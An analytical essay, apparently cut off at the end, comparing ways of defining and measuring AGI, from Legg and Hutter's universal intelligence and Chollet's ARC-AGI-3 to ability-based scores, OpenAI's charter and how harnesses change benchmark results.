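To defend a definition that no one can apply exactly, they compare it with randomness. No finite set of tests can prove that a sequence is random. But if randomness were defined as passing certain tests, someone could design a sequence that passed them all despite having an obvious pattern. Similarly, if AGI were defined by a list of benchmarks, someone could design a system that passed them all without being general.

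Universal intelligence combines doing tasks and learning them. The agent has to learn because it starts without knowing the rules, but it is scored only on its total reward. Legg and Hutter accept that an absurdly large lookup table would be intelligent if it earned enough reward. Chollet thinks a measure of intelligence should exclude such a table.

### Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and what it has experienced since. For a single task, the core of his formula is:

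generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

He measures all three by comparison with the shortest program that does the task well enough, here called the solution.

**Priors** are the share of the solution that the system contains before training. Knowledge unrelated to the task hardly counts.

**Experience** is the relevant information in training that the system has not yet absorbed, again measured as a share of the solution. Chollet counts only the steps of a course that a learner needs, which might be ten for a fast learner and a hundred for a slow one.

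**Generalization difficulty** is the share of the solution still missing when the system's starting knowledge is combined with the simplest program that handles every training example correctly. Suppose a system learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule is that only positive numbers are "true". If −0.1 is also "true", that rule fails, and the system needs something the rule left out.

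The full formula is Avg[ω · θ · Σ P(C) · GD ÷ (P + E)]. It sums over the possible courses of training, C, that lead to sufficient skill, weighting each by its probability, P(C). It then multiplies the sum by θ, the level of skill required, and ω, the value of having that skill, and averages the results over all the tasks in the chosen scope.

These invented figures are for three systems that end up equally good at the same task.

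| System | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Preloaded | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

They would score the same on a skill test. The slow learner's experience exceeds 1 because the learner needed the same information several times. Preloaded ranks last because it started with most of the answer and had little left to work out.

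Chollet's measure always applies to a particular scope of tasks. He thinks the only sensible scope for now is the one relevant to people, so he rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to put all minds on one absolute scale. But his formula has the same practical problem as theirs, because both rely on the same uncomputable kind of complexity.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. An experienced surgeon who has excellent judgement but is slow to pick up new skills would be an example of what defining intelligence as efficient learning leaves out.

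### How ARC-AGI-3 tests learning

Chollet also designs puzzles based on this idea. The latest set, ARC-AGI-3, comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, "as efficiently as a human can".

Each of the 135 environments is a small turn-based video game. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of move: five keys, an undo button and clicking on a cell. Nobody explains what the moves do or how to win. The player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and then carry out a plan. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

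The design addresses each part of Chollet's formula. To limit the role of priors, the games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and rely only on basic knowledge that people seem to be born with, such as that objects persist and that some things pursue goals. To keep generalization difficult, the designers check that no two games are too alike. They reject a pair if one program could solve both games in less than half the combined length of two separate solutions. They also keep 110 of the games private.

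The test measures experience by counting actions. The score for a level is the human action count divided by the AI's, then squared. If the human count is 10, an AI that takes 20 actions scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels carry more weight, and extra credit for beating the human count is capped. Reasoning between moves does not count as an action, however much time or money it takes.

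The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the environments. Ten members of the public tried each game, and it qualified if at least two of them finished every level. So people have solved every game, but a typical person might not solve them all. The human baseline for a level is the median result among those who completed it. If five of the ten succeed, the third-best result is the baseline, and seven people fall short of it.

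A more important limitation is that the score does not include priors. A system that had practised on thousands of similar games would need fewer actions, and its score would look like fast learning. The foundation believes something like this happened with the two earlier ARC benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's number code for colours in its reasoning, even though the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. The official leaderboard therefore tries to leave out systems specially prepared for the games, but outsiders can't always know what a developer trained a model on.

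In March 2026 the leading models scored below 1%. Scores that autumn were far higher but varied greatly with the harness. Even a perfect score would not establish AGI by the foundation's own definition. The foundation says the benchmark measures the remaining gap between AI and people, and it expects to need new versions as that gap changes.

An action count also shows little about how a player learned. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) provides recordings for studying this, in which people think aloud while working out the games.

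### LeCun and Hassabis on human generality

ARC-AGI-3 takes human learning as the standard. But in December 2025 Yann LeCun, Meta's outgoing chief AI scientist, said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence was "complete BS" because people are specialised too. He argued that people seem general to themselves only because they can't imagine the problems they can't solve (quoted in Fast Company, 2025).

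Goldfeder, Wyder and LeCun, with Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, later set out the argument in full. They argue that evolution equipped people to survive in the physical world, which is why they find walking easy and chess hard, while the reverse is true for computers. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player in history, but programs that beat him are not especially hard to write. They conclude that he is good at chess only by comparison with other humans.

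Chess is a weak example because it concerns level of skill rather than breadth. Carlsen can play chess, even if a machine can play it better. Chollet's examples are more convincing. People quickly find nearly the shortest route through a small set of points, but they do worse than one of the simplest possible rules at finding the longest. They are good at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, worse in three, and effectively unable to do it in four, which seems to be beyond what people can learn.

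Even so, Chollet draws a milder conclusion than LeCun. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. Human bodies evolved for life on the savanna, yet people can swim across lakes and climb Everest, though they couldn't survive on Venus. He thinks human intelligence is general in the same limited way. Legg and Hutter similarly wondered in 2007 whether a person would score much higher on their scale than some machine learning programs.

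Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied to LeCun on X within days. As The Decoder reports in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis agrees that any finite system must specialise somewhat. But he claims that, with enough time, memory and data, a brain could in theory learn anything computable, because it is roughly a Turing machine, the idealised computer that can run any program. He is impressed that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess.

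Goldfeder and colleagues deny that they are confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. They take universal intelligence to mean acting intelligently in every computable environment, and general intelligence, as Hassabis uses the term, to mean being able to adapt to any computable task given enough time and resources. They think people can do neither. They doubt that brains are approximately Turing machines, but say it would make little difference if they were, because people have limited memory, time and attention and so can deal with only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

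I think they are right about the Turing machine argument. An ordinary laptop with enough memory can run any program too, and nobody calls it AGI for that reason. Running a program is also much easier than discovering it from experience. Hassabis's point about invention is stronger. People have learned calculus and built airliners, neither of which their ancestors needed to survive, so the range of things they can learn extends well beyond what evolution selected for. Chollet adds that people extend that range further by working together and using tools, although he doesn't think this makes them universal.

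LeCun and Hassabis disagree less about human abilities than their exchange suggests. Both accept that people have limits and can learn a great many things. LeCun thinks those limits make the word "general" wrong, while Hassabis uses it for a very wide range of abilities that learning can extend. Both also care about learning, and in January 2026 Hassabis listed gaps in the ability to learn among AI's remaining shortcomings (Fortune, 2026).

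### What the no-free-lunch theorem shows

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue against generality using the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Under this theorem, all methods of solving problems do equally well on average across every possible problem, if each problem counts equally.

For example, suppose a learner sees the first two digits of a three-digit sequence of 0s and 1s and has to predict the third. The rule "repeat the last digit" is right for four of the eight possible sequences (000, 011, 100 and 111), and the opposite rule, "change the last digit", is right for the other four. Any other rule also gets four right, because each opening pair has two possible endings and the rule can predict only one of them.

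Now suppose the digits record whether it rained on three days in a row, in a place where the weather stays the same from one day to the next 80% of the time. "Repeat the last digit" is then right 80% of the time and its opposite only 20%. The theorem is still true, but it no longer applies because the sequences aren't equally likely.

The real world is like the rainy example. Objects persist and physical laws stay the same, so some patterns are much more common than others. Chollet points out that the problems that matter in our universe are not an even sample of all conceivable ones. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem does not apply to universal intelligence because their weights are not equal.

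The theorem shows that a learner needs assumptions that suit its world, but those assumptions don't have to be narrow. For example, the assumption that similar causes have similar effects is useful in medicine, cooking and almost everything else.

Goldfeder and colleagues present a second argument, about resources, as a restatement of the theorem. A system that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks will have almost none for each, so one that concentrates on a few should do better. They therefore call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible. But Legg and Hutter don't weight all environments equally. Their weights add up to no more than 1, so a finite number of environments carry nearly all of the total weight. They also propose a scale with no pass mark, which can be useful even if no system could reach the top.

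The resource argument is more persuasive for practical systems. AlphaFold greatly improved the prediction of protein shapes because its designers built and trained it for that purpose. Training one model on several tasks can also make it worse at some of them. However, Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that such training can help when the tasks have something in common, and large language models are a striking example of skills carrying over from one task to another. Whether a specialist performs better therefore depends on how much the tasks overlap, which has to be tested by experiment.

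### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI can adapt to outperform humans at any task they can do, and to perform useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure progress by how fast it learns new skills. They believe this goal favours systems with an internal model of how the world behaves, though the definition doesn't require one.

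They sum up their case for specialisation by saying that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry. Yet SAI's scope, "any task humans can do", is as broad as that of many definitions of AGI, and SAI has to exceed human performance after learning, while some of those definitions only require matching it. They mainly relax the requirement to have all the skills at once. They acknowledge that their definition is closest to Chollet's, but they refuse to call such a system general and see no reason to keep human performance as the benchmark.

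Some of what they gain is only a better name, since dropping the word "general" resolves their complaint that a definition based on human abilities can't consistently use it. They reply that the name of a whole field's goal matters, because people who think of humans as general may aim only to imitate them. That is a reasonable worry about research priorities, but it gives no reason to think that human-level breadth is impossible.

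Learning speed is also harder to measure than Goldfeder and colleagues suggest. They argue that definitions based on doing tasks require an endless supply of benchmarks, whereas adaptation has an obvious metric. But someone still has to choose which new tasks to time and whether to count hours, examples or computing power. Speed also depends on what the system already knows. Of the three invented systems above, Preloaded would probably reach the required skill fastest because it has the least left to learn. SAI would need something like Chollet's allowance for priors to correct for this. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave open what makes a task useful, and so which tasks beyond human reach should count.

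### Generality relative to a set of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that calling a system "general" means nothing until one specifies the set of tasks, how often each comes up, how to score performance, and what resources the system may use. Majumdar's definition covers both doing tasks and learning them. A system must succeed on most tasks, adapt to a new task within a limited budget, and benefit from experience with earlier ones.

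The proof that generality is relative uses a single agent that does one task well and another badly. The agent can meet the standard if the first task is the only one that ever comes up, but not if the second is. Jagged, the invented system that is excellent at mathematics but poor at learning, would likewise look general to someone who mostly gave it mathematics problems.

Majumdar shows that if an AGI had to succeed on every possible mix of tasks, its rating would be its score on its worst task, because one possible mix contains only that task.

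Majumdar also argues that a claim of AGI is fragile. If the standard is success on 95% of tasks, a system that succeeds on 97% qualifies. But if tasks that it always fails replace a random 3% of the mix, its success rate falls to about 94% and it no longer qualifies. Majumdar concludes that arbitrarily small changes can have this effect, but the proof only guarantees it for changes larger than the permitted failure rate, which is 5% here. The fragility also depends on how far the system exceeds the standard, since one that started at 99% would still pass after the same replacement, with 96%.

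Generality can be relative to a list of tasks without being arbitrary, since a list of the tasks people actually face is a better basis for a definition than one chosen to make a product look good. Legg and Hutter's definition meets Majumdar's demand for a stated mix of tasks, because its weights provide one, and Chollet's leaves room for one in its scope and task values. "Anything a human can do" states no mix, so two people can accept that definition and still disagree about a particular system because one is thinking of exam questions and the other of running a household for a year.

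## What human level is measured against: abilities or paid work

Definitions of AGI that mention human level need to say which human performance they mean. Some compare AI with people on the mental abilities that psychologists test, and others compare it with people at their jobs. The choice matters because an AI could match people at reasoning, remembering and recognising faces and still know too little accountancy to be useful to an accountancy firm. Another AI could do most of the firm's work but be unable to recall a conversation from the day before.

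### The abilities of a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed definition based on abilities. It requires an AGI to have mental abilities at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper has 33 authors, including Gary Marcus, who thinks reports of AGI's arrival are exaggerated, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks.

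Hendrycks and colleagues take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which most major intelligence tests now follow. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many different tests and looking for groups of tests on which scores rise and fall together. Each group is evidence of a broad ability, such as short-term memory, which contains narrower ones, such as repeating a list of digits. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) sets out one standard version with 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and bodily movement. Hendrycks and colleagues leave those three out because they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors and limbs. They settle on ten abilities, each worth 10 points out of 100.

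| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | from recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | unfamiliar problems, planning, working out what others know | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | holding information in mind and changing it | 2 | 4 |
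| Long-term memory storage | keeping new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | producing stored knowledge quickly and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | interpreting and creating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

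A third of GPT-5's 30-point gain comes from seeing and hearing, on which GPT-4 scored zero. Both models scored zero for memory storage, whose tests include recalling, a day later, the name of someone the system met or the ending of a novel draft the user shared. On retrieval, which concerns what a model learned in training, both models could produce ideas and facts quickly, but neither earned any points for avoiding hallucinations, which are confident false statements. One test is a question about Napoleon's strategy in a South African campaign that never took place.

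Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, but they accept that other weights would be reasonable. Equal weights produce some odd comparisons. For example, moving a mouse pointer quickly is worth one point, the same as planning. Because of the cap of 10, ability beyond what the tests require adds no points, so the total mostly shows how far a system falls short of the standard and where.

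The standard is higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. A score of 100 means mastering everything on the list, which Hendrycks and colleagues say is more than having a college degree. It is unclear how a typical graduate would score. Burnell and colleagues, who published their own framework for Google DeepMind five months later, object that earlier efforts lack robust comparisons with human performance. GPT-5's score of 57% therefore doesn't mean that it beat 57% of adults or that it can do 57% of what an ordinary graduate can.

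The tests also may not measure the same things in machines as in people. Aguilera Briones points out that a standard procedure makes results repeatable but doesn't rule this out. In one working-memory test, the task is to put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order. People must remember the words, but a language model can usually reread them in the conversation, so a perfect score may be weaker evidence of its memory.

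### Human-level AI and economy-level AI

Hendrycks and colleagues say their definition concerns human-level AI, not what they call economy-level AI. They test abilities that well-educated people often have rather than specialised professional knowledge, and they don't require one system to have the combined skills of all educated people. They use the term "Replacement AI" for AI that does almost all tasks, including physical work, better and more affordably than people.

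This distinction avoids the problem in the earlier arithmetic, where listing every profession's skills set a standard that almost nobody could meet. A well-educated adult can't perform surgery without training, and an AGI under this definition wouldn't have to either. It would have to learn and remember, which is why the zero for storage matters so much. Someone with a good general education can train for a profession only if they remember what they are taught.

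The drawback is that reaching 100% may not coincide with any particular change in the world. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that several important kinds of AI could arrive before or after AGI, including AI that can design a pandemic virus and AI that can do all of AI research without people. A government worried about either would learn little from the total score, since a system scoring 60% could be dangerous in biology while another scoring 95% might not be.

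The published totals also lag behind new models. The project site of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, a paper from November 2026, took its scores from the original table. The definition describes tasks rather than fixing a set of questions, and anyone can grade a system using the best tests available. Others could therefore publish scores for newer models, though two graders might disagree.

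### When one ability scores zero

Adding up the ten scores lets a strength make up for a weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall with a zero for memory storage and would suffer from a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting the whole profile as well as the total. They also compare a mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest part, a comparison that doesn't fit well with a score that adds the parts together.

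Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, takes the engine idea more seriously and proposes a different aggregation rule. It relies on a family of averages with an adjustable setting, *p*. For ten scores *s*₁ to *s*₁₀, each out of 100, the average is

AGI_p = ((*s*₁^p + … + *s*₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

The lower *p* is, the more a weak score lowers the result. GPT-5's percentage scores on the ten abilities are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30.

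- With *p* = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, (90 + 100 + … + 30) ÷ 10 = 57.
- With *p* = 0.5, it averages the square roots of the scores, which comes to about 7.0, and squares the result to get 49.
- At *p* = 0, where the formula as written would divide by zero, mathematicians use the geometric mean. This multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. One of GPT-5's scores is zero, so the product is zero, and so is the mean.
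- With *p* = −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. This is also zero whenever any score is.

No single value of *p* is obviously right, so Fourati averages the results over every value from −1 to 1. This integrated measure gives GPT-4 a score of 7 and GPT-5 a score of 24. (The calculation starts from an ordinary average of 58 for GPT-5, one point above the figure that Hendrycks and colleagues now give.)

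Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5, when it should be zero. The calculation replaces any zero score with a tiny number, or floor, of 0.000001 to keep the mean from collapsing to zero. This floor produces a mean of about 16 if the scores are fractions of 1, as in the paper's appendix, but about 10 if they are out of 100, as in the paper's main formula. On the fractional scale, a floor of one hundredth would produce a mean of about 39, and a floor of one trillionth about 4. The 16 therefore depends on the choice of floor at least as much as on GPT-5's abilities.

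The integrated score is much less sensitive to the floor. With a true zero in its place, GPT-5's current profile scores about 22, close to the published 24. But the range of *p* it averages over is also arbitrary. Averaging from 0 to 1 would give a much higher number than averaging from −1 to 1, because GPT-5 scores close to zero throughout the negative half.

Fourati supports the measure by noting that GPT-5's score of 24 is close to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. GPT-4's score of 7 is similarly close to its 6% on a hard reasoning benchmark. This is weak support because a benchmark percentage depends on how difficult its designers made the questions. An easier set of puzzles would have matched the ordinary average instead.

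Strict averages are also too sensitive to scores near zero. If GPT-5's successor could store a little information and scored 1% for memory storage instead of 0%, the ordinary average would rise by a tenth of a point, but the geometric mean would jump from 0 to 39. Raising the memory score from 1% to 30% would then add only about 15 points, though that improvement would matter far more to anyone using the system.

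Another difficulty is how finely to divide the abilities, since a longer list of skills makes it more likely that a system will fail completely at one of them. GPT-5 scores 70% for on-the-spot reasoning but zero for adaptation, one of the five skills within it, which involves working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback. If the strict rule also applies to these narrower skills, GPT-5's score for reasoning falls to zero. So do its scores for working memory, retrieval, vision, hearing and speed, which leaves seven of the ten abilities at zero instead of one.

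The choice of average does not affect whether a system qualifies as AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which requires a score of 100%. No ability can score above 100%, so their plain sum, like any of these averages, reaches 100% only when all ten abilities do. The choice changes how close a system seems to AGI, but it would decide whether the system qualifies only if someone lowered the pass mark to, say, 90%.

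### Google DeepMind's profiles

Google DeepMind's framework of March 2026 avoids the problem by not producing a total. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (of speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking, such as recognising when it is probably wrong. Executive functions include planning and resisting a tempting but unhelpful response. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

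Burnell and colleagues list learning as a separate faculty, but not mathematics or reading, which make up a fifth of the score used by Hendrycks and colleagues. They also leave out speed because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, although they want testers to measure it as well. Under this list, GPT-5 would lose two of its perfect scores and face new tests in areas where language models have often been weak. The same model can therefore look rather different under two reasonable lists of human abilities.

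An assessment has three stages:

1. Testers give the AI a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that developers can't train on them, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results.
2. A large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions, with the same instructions and access to tools.
3. For each faculty, the testers work out what percentage of the people the AI outperformed.

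The sample consists of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to finishing high school in the United States, and who are otherwise representative of the population. Burnell and colleagues want a broad range of people, but they also want to know how AI will handle real situations that require adult knowledge and some schooling. DeepMind's 2023 grid used percentiles of adults with the relevant skill. This sample isn't limited to such adults, so outperforming half of it will often be easier than reaching "Competent" on that grid.

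Burnell and colleagues describe three possible results. A system might fall below the median person in at least one of the ten faculties, in which case it would probably struggle with some real tasks. It might beat the median in all ten, or reach the 99th percentile in all ten. They prefer the 99th percentile to the best score in the sample because a single top score is hard to estimate reliably. Even at the 99th percentile, they would want more evidence before drawing conclusions, since no sample includes the full range of human ability. They don't say which result would make a system AGI, so two people could agree on a system's profile and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

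The paper's example profiles describe invented systems. When the paper appeared, tests did not exist for much of its list of faculties. Burnell and colleagues announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests, covering the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon describes entering two sets of tests and winning the prize for executive functions. No complete profile of a real model seems to have appeared by late 2026.

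*AwarenessBench* (2026) is the nearest substitute, but it covers only part of the range. It compares language models with people who have at least a secondary education, much like DeepMind's proposed sample. The leading models matched people on many cognitive functions and occasionally did better, but they were behind in metacognition and self-awareness. On average across the functions, 45 points separated the highest and lowest models, compared with 9 for the human groups. Part of that difference may come from comparing single models with group averages, which even out differences between individuals. The weakness in metacognition also matters for work, because an employee who can't tell when to ask for help needs close supervision.

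### Whether models have a common factor

In typical studies of people, the g factor accounts for 40–60% of the differences between test scores. If AI models showed the same pattern, a total score would be more informative than their uneven profiles suggest.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for a general intelligence factor in language models by treating them as test-takers. Scores on every pair of the eight benchmarks were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.82. Among 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science, one factor accounted for 90% of the differences in scores. On that measure, language models have more "general intelligence", in the psychologists' sense, than people do.

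Much of this is probably an effect of how companies develop AI. They build each model to improve on the last, so later models do better than early ones on everything, which is enough to produce a strong common factor. Most companies also train on similar material from the internet. Krakauer points out both problems, neither of which arises in an ordinary sample of people.

The fall in the common factor described earlier, from 92% to 64%, is even less certain than the high starting point. The 92% comes from eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and the 64% from only four released in September 2024 or later. Krakauer sees signs of a second factor, which separates models good at long chains of reasoning from models good at recalling a wide range of facts, but says four models are too few to confirm it. Some tests had also become too easy. When all the models score close to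 100%, the differences between them are small and partly random, which weakens the correlations even if the models have not become more specialised.

A more basic problem with using a common factor to support a claim of AGI is that it describes only differences between models. If every model scores zero for memory storage, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did, the missing ability has no effect on the result. None of the benchmarks in Krakauer's main analysis tested memory from one day to the next. A group of models could therefore have an almost perfect common factor and all lack an ability that nearly every person has.

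### Nilsson's employment test

In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), the early AI researcher Nils Nilsson argued that real human-level AI would make it possible to automate most of the tasks people do for pay. He proposed an "employment test" that measures progress by the share of human jobs machines can do acceptably, rather than by a list of abilities. In September 2026, the AGI Society still included it among the tests researchers have proposed for AGI.

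Measuring machines against paid work has some clear advantages over a psychological test. Nobody has to decide whether attention is a separate ability or how many points planning deserves, because a job already combines abilities in the proportions it needs. It also matters less whether the test measures the same thing in machines as in people. A bookkeeper's client wants correct accounts and doesn't care whether the bookkeeper's working memory resembles a human one. Because the result is a fraction, the test can also show progress long before machines can do every job.

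Testing an AI on paid work is much harder, however, than testing its abilities. A psychologist can test someone's memory in an afternoon, but finding out whether an AI can manage a construction project may require a real project and take a year. Burnell and colleagues recommend using both methods, with ability tests to explain why a system fails and trials of complete pieces of work to predict its economic effects.

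The employment test also measures automation, which is not quite the same as generality. Engineers could in principle write a separate, narrow program for each of a thousand jobs, and together the programs would pass. Nilsson recognized this and argued instead for general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of those jobs. Such systems must be able to learn, so even a definition based on work depends on one of the abilities that psychologists test, at least if "general" is to mean anything.

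### The terms in OpenAI's charter

The best-known definition based on work is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Chinese writer 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("What would it take for AGI to have really arrived?"), divides this into three conditions: the systems must cover a wide range of work, do it better than people, and be highly autonomous. The definition does not require consciousness, emotion or humanlike thinking. It is less precise than it seems when applied to an actual system.

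**"Highly autonomous"** rules out some very capable tools. An AI that writes better market reports than any consultant isn't autonomous if a consultant has to choose each question and check each answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, uses a definition close to OpenAI's but leaves out autonomy, so this AI could count towards AGI under RAND's definition but not under OpenAI's. The charter doesn't specify how long a system has to work alone, or on how large a job. Autonomy can also depend on rules rather than ability. If the law requires a doctor to approve every prescription, even a system that never makes a mistake can't prescribe on its own.

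The psychological definitions are also vague about autonomy. Aguilera Briones notes that the well-educated-adult standard omits it and does not specify whether it is enough for a system to perform well when prompted.

"Outperform" needs a comparison group, which could be the average worker in each job, a good one, or the best. RAND's definition requires only work "at or above human level", so a system that exactly matched people everywhere would be AGI under that definition but not under the charter. The charter also doesn't mention cost. An AI that did better legal work than a lawyer at ten times the price would outperform the lawyer, but no client would have a reason to switch. "Replacement AI", as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, has to be cheaper as well as better, so it is a much more useful guide to what would happen to jobs.

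**"Most"** could refer to jobs, workers, hours or money. Here is an invented economy of 100 people:

| Kind of work | Workers | Average pay | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care and cleaning | 40 | $30,000 | $1.2 million |
| Building and driving | 20 | $50,000 | $1.0 million |
| Office administration | 20 | $50,000 | $1.0 million |
| Software, law and finance | 20 | $120,000 | $2.4 million |

Suppose an AI outperforms people at the work in the last two rows and can't do the work in the first two at all. It can do the work of only 40 people out of 100, but those 40 earn $3.4 million of the $5.6 million total, or 61%, so by value it can do most of the work. "Economically valuable" suggests counting by money, and on that reading a system could be AGI without being able to change a bandage or drive a van.

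Another problem with "economically valuable" is that AI changes what work is worth. If competition from the AI halved pay in office administration, software, law and finance, and other wages stayed the same, the AI's share of total pay would fall to $1.7 million out of $3.9 million, or 44%. It would then do less than half of the economically valuable work and no longer be AGI, although its abilities had not changed. A sensible version of the definition would fix the list of jobs and their value at a particular date, such as 2018, when OpenAI published the charter.

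The charter's definition excludes unpaid work, so looking after one's own children doesn't count, even though it calls for the same abilities as paid childcare. Physical work does count, because the charter doesn't exclude it, and a large part of the economy involves lifting, repairing, cooking or cleaning. Whether a system with no body could meet the "most" requirement depends on how large that part is. People often seem to read the charter as covering only office work, which changes the definition.

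Money can also be a poor sign of generality. Hendrycks and colleagues say this of the profit threshold that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered, noting that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. The objection applies less to OpenAI's charter, which requires outperforming humans at most work, because a single profitable product wouldn't meet that standard.

A definition based on work is still better for predicting how AI will affect employment, as long as it specifies the jobs, the workers and the cost. A list of abilities is more useful to researchers, because they can do more with a score of zero for memory storage than with a finding that an AI failed as an office manager. The charter's short definition is too vague for either purpose.

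### How the wording changes forecasts

Small differences between definitions can greatly change predictions. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and they published the results in 2024 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median date was 2047. They also asked about the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the median date was 2116.

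A gap of 69 years is hard to justify. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines should become able to do every occupation at about the same time as they become able to do every task. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* explains the later date by saying that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines. But for both questions, respondents were instructed to consider whether machines could do the work and to ignore whether anyone would adopt them. Some may have thought about adoption anyway. They probably imagined different things for the two questions, because "full automation of labour" suggests a society without jobs, while "every task" sounds more like a technical achievement.

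The answers also changed over time. A similar survey a year earlier had produced medians of 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations, so the dates became 13 and 48 years earlier in a single year. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, presenting the same definition differently can move the answer by another ten to fifteen years. Forecasts from all the methods that RAND reviewed have shifted towards earlier dates, and that shared direction is better evidence than any of the dates.

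More specific wording would remove some of the ambiguity. For example, a survey could ask when AI will outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. This question specifies the comparison group, replaces the charter's "most" with "every", and excludes manual work.

Leaving out physical jobs should make the date earlier, while requiring AI to beat nine in ten professionals in every other occupation should make it later. A forecaster could therefore give this milestone an earlier or later date than the charter's AGI while expecting the same progress in the technology.

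## What counts as the system: a model, its tools or many systems

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "systems", in the plural, while Hendrycks and colleagues define it as "an AI". Neither definition specifies what counts as part of the system. A language model on its own is a file of numbers, and people only use it through other software. Anyone judging whether a particular AI is AGI has to decide how much of that software to count as part of it.

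The choice of what counts as the system can reverse a comparison between a model and people. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, has played the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3 with at least three harnesses. It scored 13.3% with the official harness, 38.3% after OpenAI changed two settings, and 95.4% with a more elaborate harness called Schema. The model's weights, the numbers that training produces, stayed the same. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives an estimate of 48% for the average human tester. Sol therefore scored far below the average tester with the official harness and about twice as high as the average tester with Schema.

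### The bare model

Strictly speaking, nobody can test a bare model. A language model takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next piece of a word. Other software then has to pick a piece, add it to the text and run the model again. In practice, "the bare model" means the model plus the least software that lets it attempt the task.

ARC-AGI-3 tests models with the ARC Prize Foundation's standard harness, which gives every company's model the same simple interface, without tools, and lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to write. When the benchmark came out, The Decoder reported that the foundation wants to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who build software around it. With a handmade harness, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had scored 97.1% on a game the harness's makers already knew but 0% on an unfamiliar one. Most of the skill evidently came from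 the people who wrote the harness, much as Chollet credits Deep Blue's chess to its engineers.

### What the adapter changes

A harness can also make a model perform worse. Models like Sol write private reasoning before they act, and the official harness discarded that reasoning after every move. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and ideas behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. When the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

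OpenAI's two settings fix these problems. One keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. The other, called compaction, summarises a conversation that has become too long instead of cutting off its beginning. Neither setting gives the model any information about the games.

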